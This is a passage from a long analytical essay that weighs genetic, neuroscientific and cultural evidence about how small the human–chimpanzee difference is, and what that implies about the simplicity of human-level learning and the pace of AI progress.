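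A commenter under the essay objected that specialised regions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can permanently remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that damage would have the same effect if the regions had acquired their functions through learning. Damage to a computer's memory destroys the software stored there, however it got there. That seems right, and it makes brain injuries poor evidence for either side. Learning could also produce regions in consistent places, since the fibres from the eyes and ears always arrive in the same places.

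The commenter's other main objection was that artificial networks in 2015 needed far more examples than people do, which suggests that brains start with stronger priors. Language models have since learned to write and reason using fairly general learning methods, so a general learner can get much further than the commenter expected. But these models train on far more words than any child hears, so the point about priors still stands.

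Cannell and Zador disagree less about the cortex than they seem to. Like Cannell, Zador describes the visual and auditory cortex as variations on one basic circuit, and Cannell accepts that animals with small brains and short lives depend more on innate circuits. The ferret experiments show that one area of cortex can do another's job, but not that the shared circuit is simple or that a brain could learn as quickly without the older structures that supply rewards and direct attention.

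Cannell estimates that 99.999 percent of the information in the adult mind is learned. This is easily compatible with a large inherited base. If the genome's 600 million bits were the other 0.001 percent, the total would be 60 trillion bits, or 0.6 bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections, which is plausible. But a part's share of the bits is a poor guide to how much the brain's function depends on it, just as the photographs on a phone can take up far more space than the software that took them.

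### The last step in bits and in years

A list of 10,000 changes that affect the brain takes about 212,000 bits, which is 1 part in 2,800 of the 600-million-bit ceiling for everything the genome specifies and 1 part in 470 of the illustrative 100 million bits for the brain alone. If 100,000 changes affect the brain, their 1.8 million bits would be 1 part in 55 of the brain's share. The changes since the split therefore probably amount to between 0.04 and 2 percent of the older specification. But about nine-tenths of the bits in a list of changes give positions, which the estimate for the older specification leaves out. Counting only the new letters, at two bits each, would make these percentages about ten times smaller.

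The 6 million years since the split are 1.2 percent of the 500 million since the first vertebrates, or 3 percent of the 200 million since the six-layered neocortex appeared. The share would be smaller if counted in generations. If our ancestors since the first vertebrates had bred at an average age of five, there would have been 100 million generations, of which the 240,000 since the split would be about 0.2 percent.

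These ratios don't measure how much each part contributed to human learning, since a change that doubles a population of dividing cells takes no more bits than one that barely has an effect. The years don't measure effort well either, since for most of that time selection was preserving what already worked or adapting animals to other ways of life. Neither ratio includes what people learn from one another.

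The ratios also describe what humans happened to inherit, which may be more than a capable learner needs. Birds evolved much of their forebrain separately, and crows do well without a neocortex. But the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had basal ganglia, a hippocampus and a way of learning from reward, so comparing the two groups can't show whether a brain could do without those.

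## Can so few changes produce a large change in learning ability?

A small genetic change can have a large effect if it alters a quantity that development multiplies. An ape embryo already has instructions for making cortical neurons, arranging them in layers and connecting them. If the cells that give rise to the brain divide one extra time, the same instructions act on twice as many cells. The best evidence for such changes concerns the number of neurons. People disagree about whether more neurons would be enough for human learning, and about how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to individual brains.

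### Three times the neurons

The human brain's 86 billion neurons and the chimpanzee's 28 billion both come from a small population of founding cells. As Franchini explains, these cells first divide symmetrically, each producing two more founding cells, and only later start making neurons. If a founding cell leads to the same number of neurons in both species, the human brain needs

log₂(86 ÷ 28) ≈ 1.6

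extra doublings. For example, every founding cell could divide once more, and slightly more than half of the resulting cells could then divide again. That would add 58 billion neurons without any new instructions for placing or connecting them.

Neither count is exact. Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist whose group produced the human figure, predicted the chimpanzee figure from brain size, according to a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The human figure comes from the brains of four men, a sample that Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group counted the neurons of five older women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true average. Lent, who heads that group, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion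 neurons* (2025). The uncertainty in the human count hardly affects the argument about doublings, because the human brain needs 1.1 extra doublings to reach 61 billion neurons and 1.8 to reach 99 billion.

### How long the founding cells keep multiplying

*An early cell shape transition drives evolutionary expansion of the human forebrain* (Benito-Kwiecinski, Giandomenico and colleagues, 2021) looked for these extra divisions in organoids grown from human, gorilla and chimpanzee stem cells. Three days after the cells began turning into brain tissue, the organoids of all three species looked alike. By day 5, the gorilla and chimpanzee founding cells had narrowed at one end, which happens shortly before they start making neurons. The human cells were still wide and didn't reach a similar shape until about day 8. By day 10, the human organoids covered about twice the area of the others.

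Human founding cells also divided faster, once every 18.8 hours compared with 22.1 hours in gorillas. In the researchers' growth model, this difference produces 1.9 times as many neurons. Simple doubling gives the same ratio after about five days, since human cells divide 6.3 times in 118 hours and gorilla cells 5.3 times. The team timed only about 30 cells from each species and none from chimpanzees, so the 1.9 is rough. Herculano-Houzel predicts 33 billion neurons for a gorilla, which makes the human number 2.6 times as large. If the founding stage accounts for a factor of 1.9, later stages need to account for only a further factor of 1.4.

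The gene *ZEB2* helps end the founding stage. Its activity peaked on day 5 in gorilla organoids and on day 10 in human ones. When the researchers switched it on early in human organoids, they grew to only about two-thirds of their normal area, which removed most of the size difference between human and gorilla organoids. Human organoids with only one working copy of the gene had larger clusters of founding cells.

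The timing of a single gene can therefore have a large effect on early brain growth. The experiment doesn't show how many DNA changes it took to delay *ZEB2* in humans, although several HARs lie near the gene. The useful change must also have been precise, because people born with only one working copy of *ZEB2* have Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which disrupts brain development. A change in an enhancer could have been precise enough.

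Human cells also keep multiplying for longer at the next stage, when progenitors make neurons and more progenitors at the same time. Otani, Marchetto and colleagues (2016), in *2D and 3D Stem Cell Models of Primate Cortical Development*, found that this stage lasted about 30 days in human cultures and 15 in macaque ones. They filmed dividing cells for a week, starting on day 38:

| Result of a division | Human | Macaque |
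|---|---|---|
| Two progenitors | 56% | 29% |
| One progenitor and one neuron | 23% | 27% |
| Two neurons | 21% | 44% |

On average, each dividing human progenitor produced 1.36 progenitors, and each macaque progenitor produced 0.86. So the human pool was still growing by about a third with each round of division at an age when the macaque pool was shrinking.

The researchers then put single human progenitors among macaque cells, and single macaque progenitors among human cells. Each progenitor followed its own species' schedule, even when cells of the other species outnumbered it a thousand to one. The schedule is therefore probably genetic and controlled from within each cell.

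Macaques are distant relatives, however, so part of this difference probably arose before humans and chimpanzees split. Otani and colleagues compared chimpanzee and human cells only on the timing of certain steps, and found little difference. Cells of both species took 40 to 50 days to switch from making neurons for the deep layers of the cortex to making them for the upper layers, while macaque cells took less than 20.

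*Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* (Mora-Bermúdez, Badsha and colleagues, 2016) made the closer comparison, between human and chimpanzee organoids, and found them remarkably similar in structure, cell types and gene activity. Human progenitors that were still multiplying spent longer in one stage of cell division than chimpanzee ones did. After about 52 days, a type of progenitor that tends to make neurons was nearly twice as common in chimpanzee organoids, which fits the idea that human progenitors put off making neurons. A later review, *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, counts this as a second human delay, after the one in the founding cells. The overall balance between progenitors and neurons was almost the same in the two species, so the delay at this stage can't be large. But a small delay can still have a large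 effect, because differences at successive stages multiply.

### Slower synapses

A single genetic change can also slow the maturation of a large share of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. *SRGAP2C* is a known example. Experience alters synapses more easily while they are maturing, so slower maturation could give a child more time to learn from other people.

There is fairly good evidence that human synapses mature more slowly than chimpanzee synapses, though not all studies agree. In Benito-Kwiecinski and colleagues' organoids, the activity of genes for forming synapses rose faster in gorilla tissue than in human tissue. In 2012, Xiling Liu, Mehmet Somel and colleagues reported a much larger difference in brain tissue from humans, chimpanzees and macaques that had died at various ages. In the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, the activity of a group of synapse genes peaked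 within the first year of life in chimpanzees and macaques, but at about five years in humans.

However, Otani and colleagues measured how human and chimpanzee neurons fired between days 30 and 70 in culture, and found that they matured at similar rates. The results are compatible if the species diverge mainly after birth, because ten weeks in a dish correspond to early pregnancy. Nobody has shown that a chimpanzee with slower-maturing synapses would learn more.

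### Is size enough?

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) argues that the human brain is an ordinary but very large primate brain. Herculano-Houzel's group dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei that carry a marker for neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. These ratios predict 93 billion neurons in a 1.5-kilogram primate brain and only 12 billion in a rodent brain of the same weight. The human brain has 86 billion, which is within 8 percent of the prediction for primates.

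The human brain's proportions are ordinary as well. The cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but holds 19 percent of the brain's neurons, a similar share to many other mammals. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. On this view, people may be cleverer than other primates simply because they have more neurons.

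The total number of neurons can't be all that matters, because elephants have three times as many as people. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, compared with 17 billion in humans. A defender of size can therefore argue that what matters is the number of neurons in the cortex.

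Herculano-Houzel's own comparison of humans, gorillas and baboons is a harder problem for the size view. Gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have about three times as many as gorillas, but the first tripling produced nothing like language. She suggests that abilities may grow much faster than the number of neurons, or jump once that number passes some critical level. Either is possible, but it is an extra assumption that the neuron counts don't test.

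The counts also don't measure wiring, since turning the brain into a suspension destroys every connection. Two brains could have the same number of neurons and learn in different ways. Because the human brain fits the primate rule, its size needs no special explanation in terms of cell numbers, but its circuits may still have changed.

### Could a larger brain have evolved sooner?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky instead attributes most of the difference to the brain's algorithms, its ways of processing information, arguing that a larger brain alone could have evolved much faster.

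He is right that genes would have allowed it. If the average brain had grown by just 0.1 percent per generation, it would have quadrupled in about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years. The real increase took millions of years. But natural selection enlarges an organ only while the benefit exceeds the cost, and neurons are expensive. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* puts the cost at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever the species. A human brain therefore uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's total. The 58 billion neurons that a human has and a chimpanzee lacks use

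58 × 6 = 348 kilocalories a day

which an ape would have to find by feeding for longer, on a diet that already takes up much of its day. The burden is heaviest in childhood. A newborn's brain uses nearly 90 percent of the energy the body spends at rest, and a five-year-old's still uses over 40 percent.

The same chapter estimates neuron numbers for extinct relatives from the size of their skulls: 27 to 35 billion for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and releases more energy from it, may have provided the energy for the later part of the increase. If food limited brain size, brains could have stayed small for a long time even if bigger ones would have been cleverer, so their slow growth would be evidence about diet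 rather than algorithms.

The difficulty of birth is a weaker explanation for why human brains didn't grow larger. Babies' heads barely fit through the birth canal, and Yudkowsky accepts that this could rule out a head three times as large. He doubts that it kept brains at their present size, because many people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. The birth canal also limits brain size only at birth, and most of the brain's growth comes later.

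Yudkowsky's second argument is less vulnerable to these objections. If a better algorithm had let a hominin do the same thinking with fewer neurons, and more thinking had been of little use, selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains instead grew about fourfold, so extra neurons must have been worth more to our ancestors than to other apes. Better algorithms would explain this because each added neuron would do more, but so would tools, richer food, or companions worth learning from.

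If brain size and algorithms each made the other more valuable, it may be impossible to say how much of the difference is due to each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length. Differences among living people don't answer the question either. Yudkowsky notes that brain size and IQ have a correlation of only about 0.3, and that John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of the twentieth century, evidently didn't need a brain twice the normal size. Herculano-Houzel warns against comparing differences among people with those between species, because differences among people are much smaller and have different causes.

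### Changed connections

Brain scans give more direct evidence that the wiring changed. UTMB's *How Primate Brains Differ From Humans* describes a study that used MRI to map the connections of each part of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. It found differences in the prefrontal cortex, as well as distinctively human patterns in areas of the temporal and parietal lobes linked to language and social understanding. Another review, *A Closer Look to the Evolution of Neurons in Humans and Apes*, reports that area 10, at the front of the brain, seems to be relatively larger in humans than in other apes, with more room in its upper layers for connections to other areas.

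But wiring can change without a genetic change of its own. As a primate cortex gains neurons, a smaller proportion of them send fibres to distant areas. By the rule Herculano-Houzel gives, tripling the number of cortical neurons lowers that proportion by about 16 percent. A larger brain is therefore more locally connected, even if its genes for wiring haven't changed. This trend can't easily explain why particular language areas gained connections, so some changes to wiring were probably separate from the growth in size.

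Connections also use energy. Foley and Mirazon Lahr (2023), in *Human intelligence*, discuss a study led by Valentin Riedl, in which energy use within individual brains rose in proportion to how strongly connected the tissue was. They conclude that circuitry drove the evolution of human intelligence more than brain size did. The study supports the claim that well-connected tissue uses more energy, but it is weaker evidence about evolution, because circuits that use more energy could have arisen along with a larger brain.

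Most likely, both the brain's size and its wiring changed. A few dozen enhancers as strong as HARE5 could have produced the increase in size. There is no similar estimate for the wiring, because nobody has measured how much any one genetic change alters a human circuit.

### Children and chimpanzees

Giving humans and chimpanzees the same tasks, before the humans have had much schooling, is fairer than the usual comparison of what each species has achieved. Comparing achievements exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees of various ages and 32 orangutans in 2007. The physical tasks involved finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding how tools work. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze or a pointing finger,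 and working out what someone was trying to do.

The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. The children succeeded about three-quarters of the time on the social tasks, and the chimpanzees about a third of the time. Herrmann's team proposed that humans are specially adapted for learning from others, and that this early advantage helps them acquire most of their other skills.

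Victoria Wobber and colleagues followed this up in 2014 by testing children, chimpanzees and bonobos between two and four years old. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tasks. By four they were ahead on the physical tasks too, while the apes had hardly improved. The proposal predicts this, but it would also happen if human brains were better at learning in general and developed more slowly.

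The social results may also exaggerate the difference. David Leavens and colleagues have pointed out that studies like these often test children beside a parent, with a human experimenter they can easily relate to. The apes are tested by a member of another species, often through a barrier, and many grew up in institutions. Apes raised among people tend to do better at following pointing and similar cues.

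In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested something closer to what human culture requires. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage, even after 30 hours with the box. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within a few hours. The children explained the puzzle to one another, copied successful moves and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees did almost none of this.

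### What culture adds

A modest advantage in learning from others can grow very large over many generations. Suppose each generation discovers one new skill and passes on a fraction *r* of the skills it has. The number of skills eventually settles at

1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If half the skills survive each generation, the group never has more than two. If 99 percent survive, it builds up to 100. The survival rate, *r*, has only about doubled and nobody has become better at discovering things, yet the group has fifty times as many skills. Real culture is more complicated, but the example shows how a limited change in the brain could lead to a huge difference in achievement.

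Yudkowsky discusses the same possibility as an objection to his own view. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can tell each other what they know. If population size and writing explain much of how humans developed electricity or nuclear weapons, the individual brain explains less. He thinks the causes can't be separated so neatly, because a species needs fairly clever individuals before it can have writing. He expects that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if someone could transfer skills directly from one to another.

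Two kinds of evidence support him. Even chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn a full language. And when Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils arrived with little more than the gestures they used at home, but they created a sign language among themselves without being taught one, and younger children who joined later made its grammar richer. So culture probably explains most of the difference between a modern physicist and a chimpanzee, but much less of the difference between a human toddler and a young chimpanzee in the same house, which is the only one of the two differences that has to come from the genes.

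## Does a small difference mean that human-level learning is simple?

The argument from a small genetic difference to a simple way of learning goes roughly like this:

1. It takes few bits to list the human changes that affect the brain.
2. Those changes are the reason people can learn so much more than apes.
3. Human-level learning therefore has a short description.
4. Anything with such a short description should be fairly easy for people to find and build.

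The list of genetic changes seems short, at about 27 kilobytes for 10,000 changes, and it plausibly explains why a toddler can learn things that a young chimpanzee can't. But it doesn't show that human-level learning has a short description, because it only describes what to add to an ape.

### What a short list can prove

Let *h* be a human genome and *a* an ape's, and let *K* again be the length of the shortest program that produces something. One way to describe the human genome is to describe the ape's and then list the changes, so

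*K*(*h*) ≤ *K*(*a*) + *K*(*h*|*a*)

give or take a few bits for joining the two parts. You can also start from the human genome and undo the changes:

*K*(*a*) ≤ *K*(*h*) + *K*(*a*|*h*)

Together, these mean that the two totals can't differ by more than about the length of the list. Suppose an ape's brain-building instructions take 100 million bits and the list of changes takes 212,000 bits in either direction. The human instructions then take between 99.8 and 100.2 million bits. If the ape's take only 10 million bits, which is Worden's upper limit for any animal brain, the human ones take between 9.8 and 10.2 million. A short list shows that a human brain is about as complicated as an ape's, but not how complicated either one is.

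Computer programs work the same way. A chess program might have a million lines of code, one of which sets how many moves ahead it looks. Changing that number from 4 to 8 makes the program play much better. Describing the change takes about 20 bits to pick out the line and 3 more to give the new digit. In a program of 20 lines, the same kind of change takes about 8 bits. One program is 50,000 times as long as the other, but the descriptions of the changes differ by only about 15 bits, so you can learn almost nothing about a program's length from the length of an edit to it.

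The human edits also work only on an ape. Suppose someone wrote a very short program that learned as well as a chimpanzee but worked nothing like a brain. An instruction to replace a T with a C at some position on chromosome 10 could not be applied to it. At best, someone could work out what the edits do, such as making founding cells divide for longer, and look for an equivalent change to the program.

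The size of the whole genome is better evidence than the human-chimpanzee difference that human-level learning has a fairly compact description. The genome's constrained letters hold at most about 600 million bits, and this limit doesn't depend on any comparison with chimpanzees.

### Stating a change, finding it and building the rest

The number of bits it takes to state a genetic change doesn't show how hard the change is to find. Suppose that only one of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the genome would do some job. Stating that change takes 33 bits, but finding it by testing changes at random takes about 4.5 billion tests on average. If the job takes two changes, stating them takes about 65 bits, whether or not each one helps by itself. If each helps a little by itself, finding both takes at most 18 billion tests. If neither helps without the other, there are about 40 billion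 billion pairs to test.

If 10,000 apes were born in each generation, natural selection has acted on 2.4 billion lives since the split. Repeating this process on a computer would require some equivalent of those lives, even though the result fits in 27 kilobytes.

An AI developer also has to build everything that the list of differences leaves out. A laboratory with an ape's egg and a womb would already have most of it, but a developer without them has to replace hundreds of millions of years of vertebrate evolution with something else.

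Yudkowsky argues that design problems should generally be easier for engineers than for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. For example, freely rotating wheels are very efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, because few of the intermediate forms would be useful. Natural selection is also slow. A mutation that gives its carriers 3 percent more offspring takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000.

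Yudkowsky therefore expects that anyone who could build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* would soon be able to build one like that of *Homo sapiens*. If the first took engineers 80 years, he would be astonished if the second took another 90, because he thinks human intelligence is a small addition to the chimpanzee's. He allows that it could take that long if the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* at most tasks without building anything like its brain. This exception describes AI much better than the main argument does, since language models can do advanced mathematics and nobody made them by building an ape's brain first.

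The time a step took in evolution can also mislead us about how hard it was. Yudkowsky explains this with lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. One lock takes 10 hours on average and another takes 100, so hardly anyone opens all five. Among the few who do, the 100-hour lock took no longer than the 10-hour one, because anyone who spent long on either ran out of time. Intelligent observers are like those few, since they exist only on planets where every hard step happened in time. They should therefore find the hard steps spread fairly evenly through their planet's history, however hard each one was.

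The step from ape to human took about 6 million of the roughly 4 billion years that life has existed. If there were five very hard steps, the chance of any particular one taking so little time would be under 1 percent. So this step probably wasn't extremely unlikely, which supports Yudkowsky's view that it was fairly easy once apes existed. The earlier steps could still have been extremely hard.

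### Are the main principles in the human part?

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen hopes that a few ideas will explain intelligence, as Newton's theory of gravity explained the movements of the planets, the Moon and the tides. He guesses that the most interesting of these ideas are in the human-specific DNA, but he calls this guess "conventional human chauvinism" and accepts that the human brain may be only a minor upgrade to the chimpanzee brain.

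The genetic findings so far favour his doubt over his guess. The best-studied genes, such as *ZEB2*, *ARHGAP11B* and *SRGAP2C*, affect the amount or timing of something that apes already have. None of them looks like a new principle of learning. But researchers can count cells in a dish much more easily than they can test a circuit for language, so they would probably have missed a new principle if there were one.

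Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence has no main principle and comes from many different mechanisms working together. He pointed to the hundreds of distinct regions in the brain. Nielsen replies that different regions could still follow from common principles. The size of the genome is consistent with both views, because 100 million bits could encode either a thousand separate mechanisms of 100,000 bits each or one small algorithm along with many details.

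Despite his optimism, Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in a thousand lines of code or fewer. At 40 characters a line, a thousand lines come to 40 kilobytes, which is more than the 27 kilobytes in the list of 10,000 human changes. His doubt doesn't contradict his optimism, since the list isn't a program that could run by itself. But the argument depends heavily on whether the list contains the whole idea or only changes to a much longer one.

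### Did better brains become harder to improve?

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of human evolution that small improvements to a brain kept producing substantial gains, and could do so for machines too. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Brain size grew at a steady or increasing rate over that time. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed, and other apes should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees might, for instance, have acquired a simple protolanguage while our ancestors were still developing grammar.

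He considers whether selection for intelligence became stronger, which would hide the growing difficulty. Stronger selection could hide only some of it, because mutations with hardly any benefit seldom spread. If improvements had become almost worthless, most would have disappeared.

This is a reasonable argument against a barrier to further gains in intelligence just above the level of an ape, but it only shows that the mutations helped people have more children. Yudkowsky grants that if people preferred slightly cleverer partners, a tiny improvement in thinking could have led to many more offspring. Humans also once had near competitors in the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. They died out, so the absence of rivals today is weak evidence about how hard it is to catch up.

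The speed of selection also limits how many of the human changes could build on one another. Suppose mutation B helps only once A has spread, C helps only once B has spread, and so on. At 875 generations each, 240,000 generations allow a chain of about 270 mutations. With an advantage of 1 percent instead of 3, the chain shrinks to about 90. It could be longer because B starts to help when A is common, before everyone has it, but waiting for each mutation to arise would shorten it. Thousands of independent adjustments could spread at once, but there wasn't time for a new organ in which every part depends on many earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

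In his earlier essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he suggests how ordinary improvements could still add up to a huge gap. Modelling other individuals may have led to better self-knowledge, which made language possible, which led to politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. Selection went on at the same rate, but each improvement opened the way to others, so our ancestors' abilities grew faster. He admits that the order is a guess. If something like this happened, we shouldn't expect a single change to explain human intelligence, and thousands of small genetic causes would be no surprise.

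### What natural selection was rewarding

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different explanation for how small changes could have had such large effects, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Chimpanzees don't survive by inventing technology, doing science or building up culture, so natural selection hardly favored those abilities in their ancestors. It would be unsurprising, then, if a few simple changes made a chimpanzee much better at them. Language and teaching also benefit the whole group, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little by passing on what they know.

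AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expects them to make the easy improvements as they go, so that the systems' usefulness grows more smoothly than human power did. On this view, the small genetic difference is a sign that evolution had neglected something, and human-level learning could still be complicated.

Ngo gives a 45 percent chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because selection didn't favour it directly. He gives a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that culture is of little use until an animal is already good at thinking and dealing with others, and a 15 percent chance that it is too complicated for them to evolve. The arithmetic of copying gives some support to the second explanation. If animals copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it passes along a chain of ten on average, and at 95 percent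 the average chain is twenty. If a small gain in accuracy suddenly makes culture worthwhile, AI developers could run into the same jump however carefully they aimed for usefulness.

Developers can also neglect things. Ngo's example is that AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also often train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that more general abilities will follow, which is close to what happened in evolution. A commenter answers that the target matters most, because even developers who search as blindly as evolution would keep checking whether their systems are useful. That seems right for abilities people already know how to test, but less convincing for ones nobody has thought of testing.

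Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, puts more weight on what minds contain than on how they are designed. In his view, people are capable largely because they draw on a vast stock of knowledge and methods that others worked out. Hanson points out that when early humans gained a useful change in the brain, chimpanzees couldn't copy it, because genes don't cross between species. Useful ideas spread among humans by imitation, and he expects AI developers to copy each other's improvements too. If he is right, the list of genetic differences is short partly because most of what makes humans powerful isn't in the genome, and anyone building a human-level AI would also have to supply it.

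In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope makes the related argument that an animal can learn a great deal in its life, but nearly all of it is lost at death, and the genome gains almost nothing. Once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge, their abilities grew very quickly. Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap in AI, because AI training doesn't discard its results every generation. This argument is persuasive about the growth of human technology, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by that knowledge, can't learn most of it.

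### A compact algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that the cortex runs a compact learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't yet found. In two posts in 2025, he described the cortex as a more or less uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units that starts out random and acquires nearly all its knowledge through learning. He thinks the algorithm must be very general because people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The algorithm also has to fit in a genome that builds the rest of the body.

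Hardly any of this depends on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. All living mammals have the same basic layers in the neocortex. If Byrnes is right, the learning algorithm may therefore be about 200 million years old, and evolution mainly enlarged and adjusted it after humans and chimpanzees split. This account fits the genetic evidence better than Nielsen's guess.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI systems that learn from reward, has a similar view of animals in general. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel quotes him as saying that building a squirrel's mind would get someone most of the way to building a human's. Patel adds that squirrel-level intelligence appeared right after the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups first appear as fossils, which might mean that the algorithm is easy to find. But the Cambrian explosion was about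 540 million years ago, and mammals, including squirrels, appeared more than 300 million years later.

Birds provide better evidence that the search isn't hopeless. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, notes that ravens are very clever although their brains are quite different from ours. Patel relays a suggestion from the writers Gwern and Carl Shulman that several lineages evolved an algorithm that works better in a larger brain, but few could take advantage of it by growing one. A bird with a much heavier brain couldn't fly, while our ancestors had hands for using tools and could get more energy from their food. If so, humans mostly gained a way of life in which the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks.

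Learning in the cortex may also depend heavily on other parts of the brain. StationLM's summary of an interview with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes a cortex that learns how the world works and older structures whose innate rewards steer what it learns. Marblestone thinks the genome encodes both compactly. If the steering depends on hundreds of specific rewards and reflexes, they could take up far more of the genome than the cortex's learning algorithm.

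Byrnes thinks a compact algorithm can still be hard to discover. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. He compares the problem to putting wheels on suitcases, a simple idea that people overlooked for a long time. But he expects fast progress once a system of this kind does anything impressive. From that point, he thinks it might take at most 30 person-years of research to make the system far more capable than people. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast based on today's methods, puts the equivalent effort at millions of person-years.

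The small gap between humans and chimpanzees gives Byrnes's view some support. If developers built something that learned as an ape's cortex does, a modest redesign might take it to the human level. But evolution used billions of lives to find that redesign, so the gap can't justify a figure like 30 person-years. The gap also has little bearing on language models. Byrnes thinks they will never reach human-level learning because they learn mainly by imitating human text, so existing human knowledge limits them. Models have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so at least in mathematics that limit is weaker than he expected.

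### What today's AI systems show

The code that trains a language model can be very short. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for teaching and research, trains a copy of the 2019 model GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code. It relies on a large library of mathematical software, and the leading companies use far more code, but the central method fits on a few pages. This makes Nielsen's thousand-line limit look less certain than it did when he wrote it.

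GPT-2 also provides a real example of a tiny edit with a large effect. To go from the smallest version to the largest, you change three settings: the number of layers from 12 to 48, the width of each layer from 768 to 1,600, and the number of attention heads, which pick out relevant earlier words, from 12 to 25. Stating the new numbers takes a few dozen bits. The network becomes about twelve times as large and writes noticeably better text. It needs a lot more computing but almost no extra description, much as an ape needs more food for an extra round of cell division but few extra letters of DNA.

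The trained model that Patel discusses, a version of Meta's Llama 3, has 70 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which take up 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each. It was trained on text containing 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone with the code, the text and the random starting values could in principle reproduce the weights, so the model has a short description for anyone who already has the text. As with the ape genome, the short description leaves out most of the information the receiver needs.

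By the age of 13, most children have heard fewer than 100 million words. The model's 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The word count leaves out what children learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, and the model learns about far more subjects than any child. Even so, Zador can reasonably cite a gap this large to support his view that animals rely mostly on innate structure.

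Whether short training code can fairly be compared with the genome depends on what training replaces. If training replaces only the learning in one childhood, the code plays the same role as the genome, and the genome evidently holds something valuable that the code lacks. If training also has to replace evolution, the code is more like mutation and selection. Natural selection can be described in a sentence, but the animals it produces are complicated. In the same way, short training code would show that a simple search can produce a capable learner, but the learner itself could be extremely complicated.

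Karpathy leans towards the second reading and calls the main stage of training "crappy evolution". Evolution prepares an animal's brain before birth, whereas a network starts from random numbers and has to get its starting abilities from text. Patel objects that evolution couldn't have stored much in so little DNA, and mostly supplied a way to acquire knowledge. Karpathy accepts much of this but thinks that during training the network both memorises facts and develops general methods, including the ability to learn from the text it is currently reading.

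The number of bits suggests that most of the training is closer to a childhood than to evolution. If the network needed an equivalent for all 600 million bits of constrained DNA, they would fill about 0.05 percent of the space in its weights. The rest is available for the kind of knowledge people learn during life. But finding those bits could still have taken most of the training, so this doesn't refute Karpathy.

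Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that people have more than a head start. Evolution could have prepared us for seeing and walking, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People still learn them from fairly few examples, which he takes as a sign that the human way of learning is better in general. This is the best evidence in this debate for a compact principle that AI lacks, though people may also be reusing older abilities, such as a sense of space or grammar.

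Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the difference in data is a "genuine puzzle" but probably doesn't matter in practice. He places the training of language models somewhere between evolution and human learning. Once trained, they can adapt quickly to a million tokens of new material. Patel calculates that, measured in computer memory, a model stores 35 million times as much per token from text in front of it as from its training text. But a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the gain in information is at most a few hundredfold.

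### What follows about sudden progress in AI

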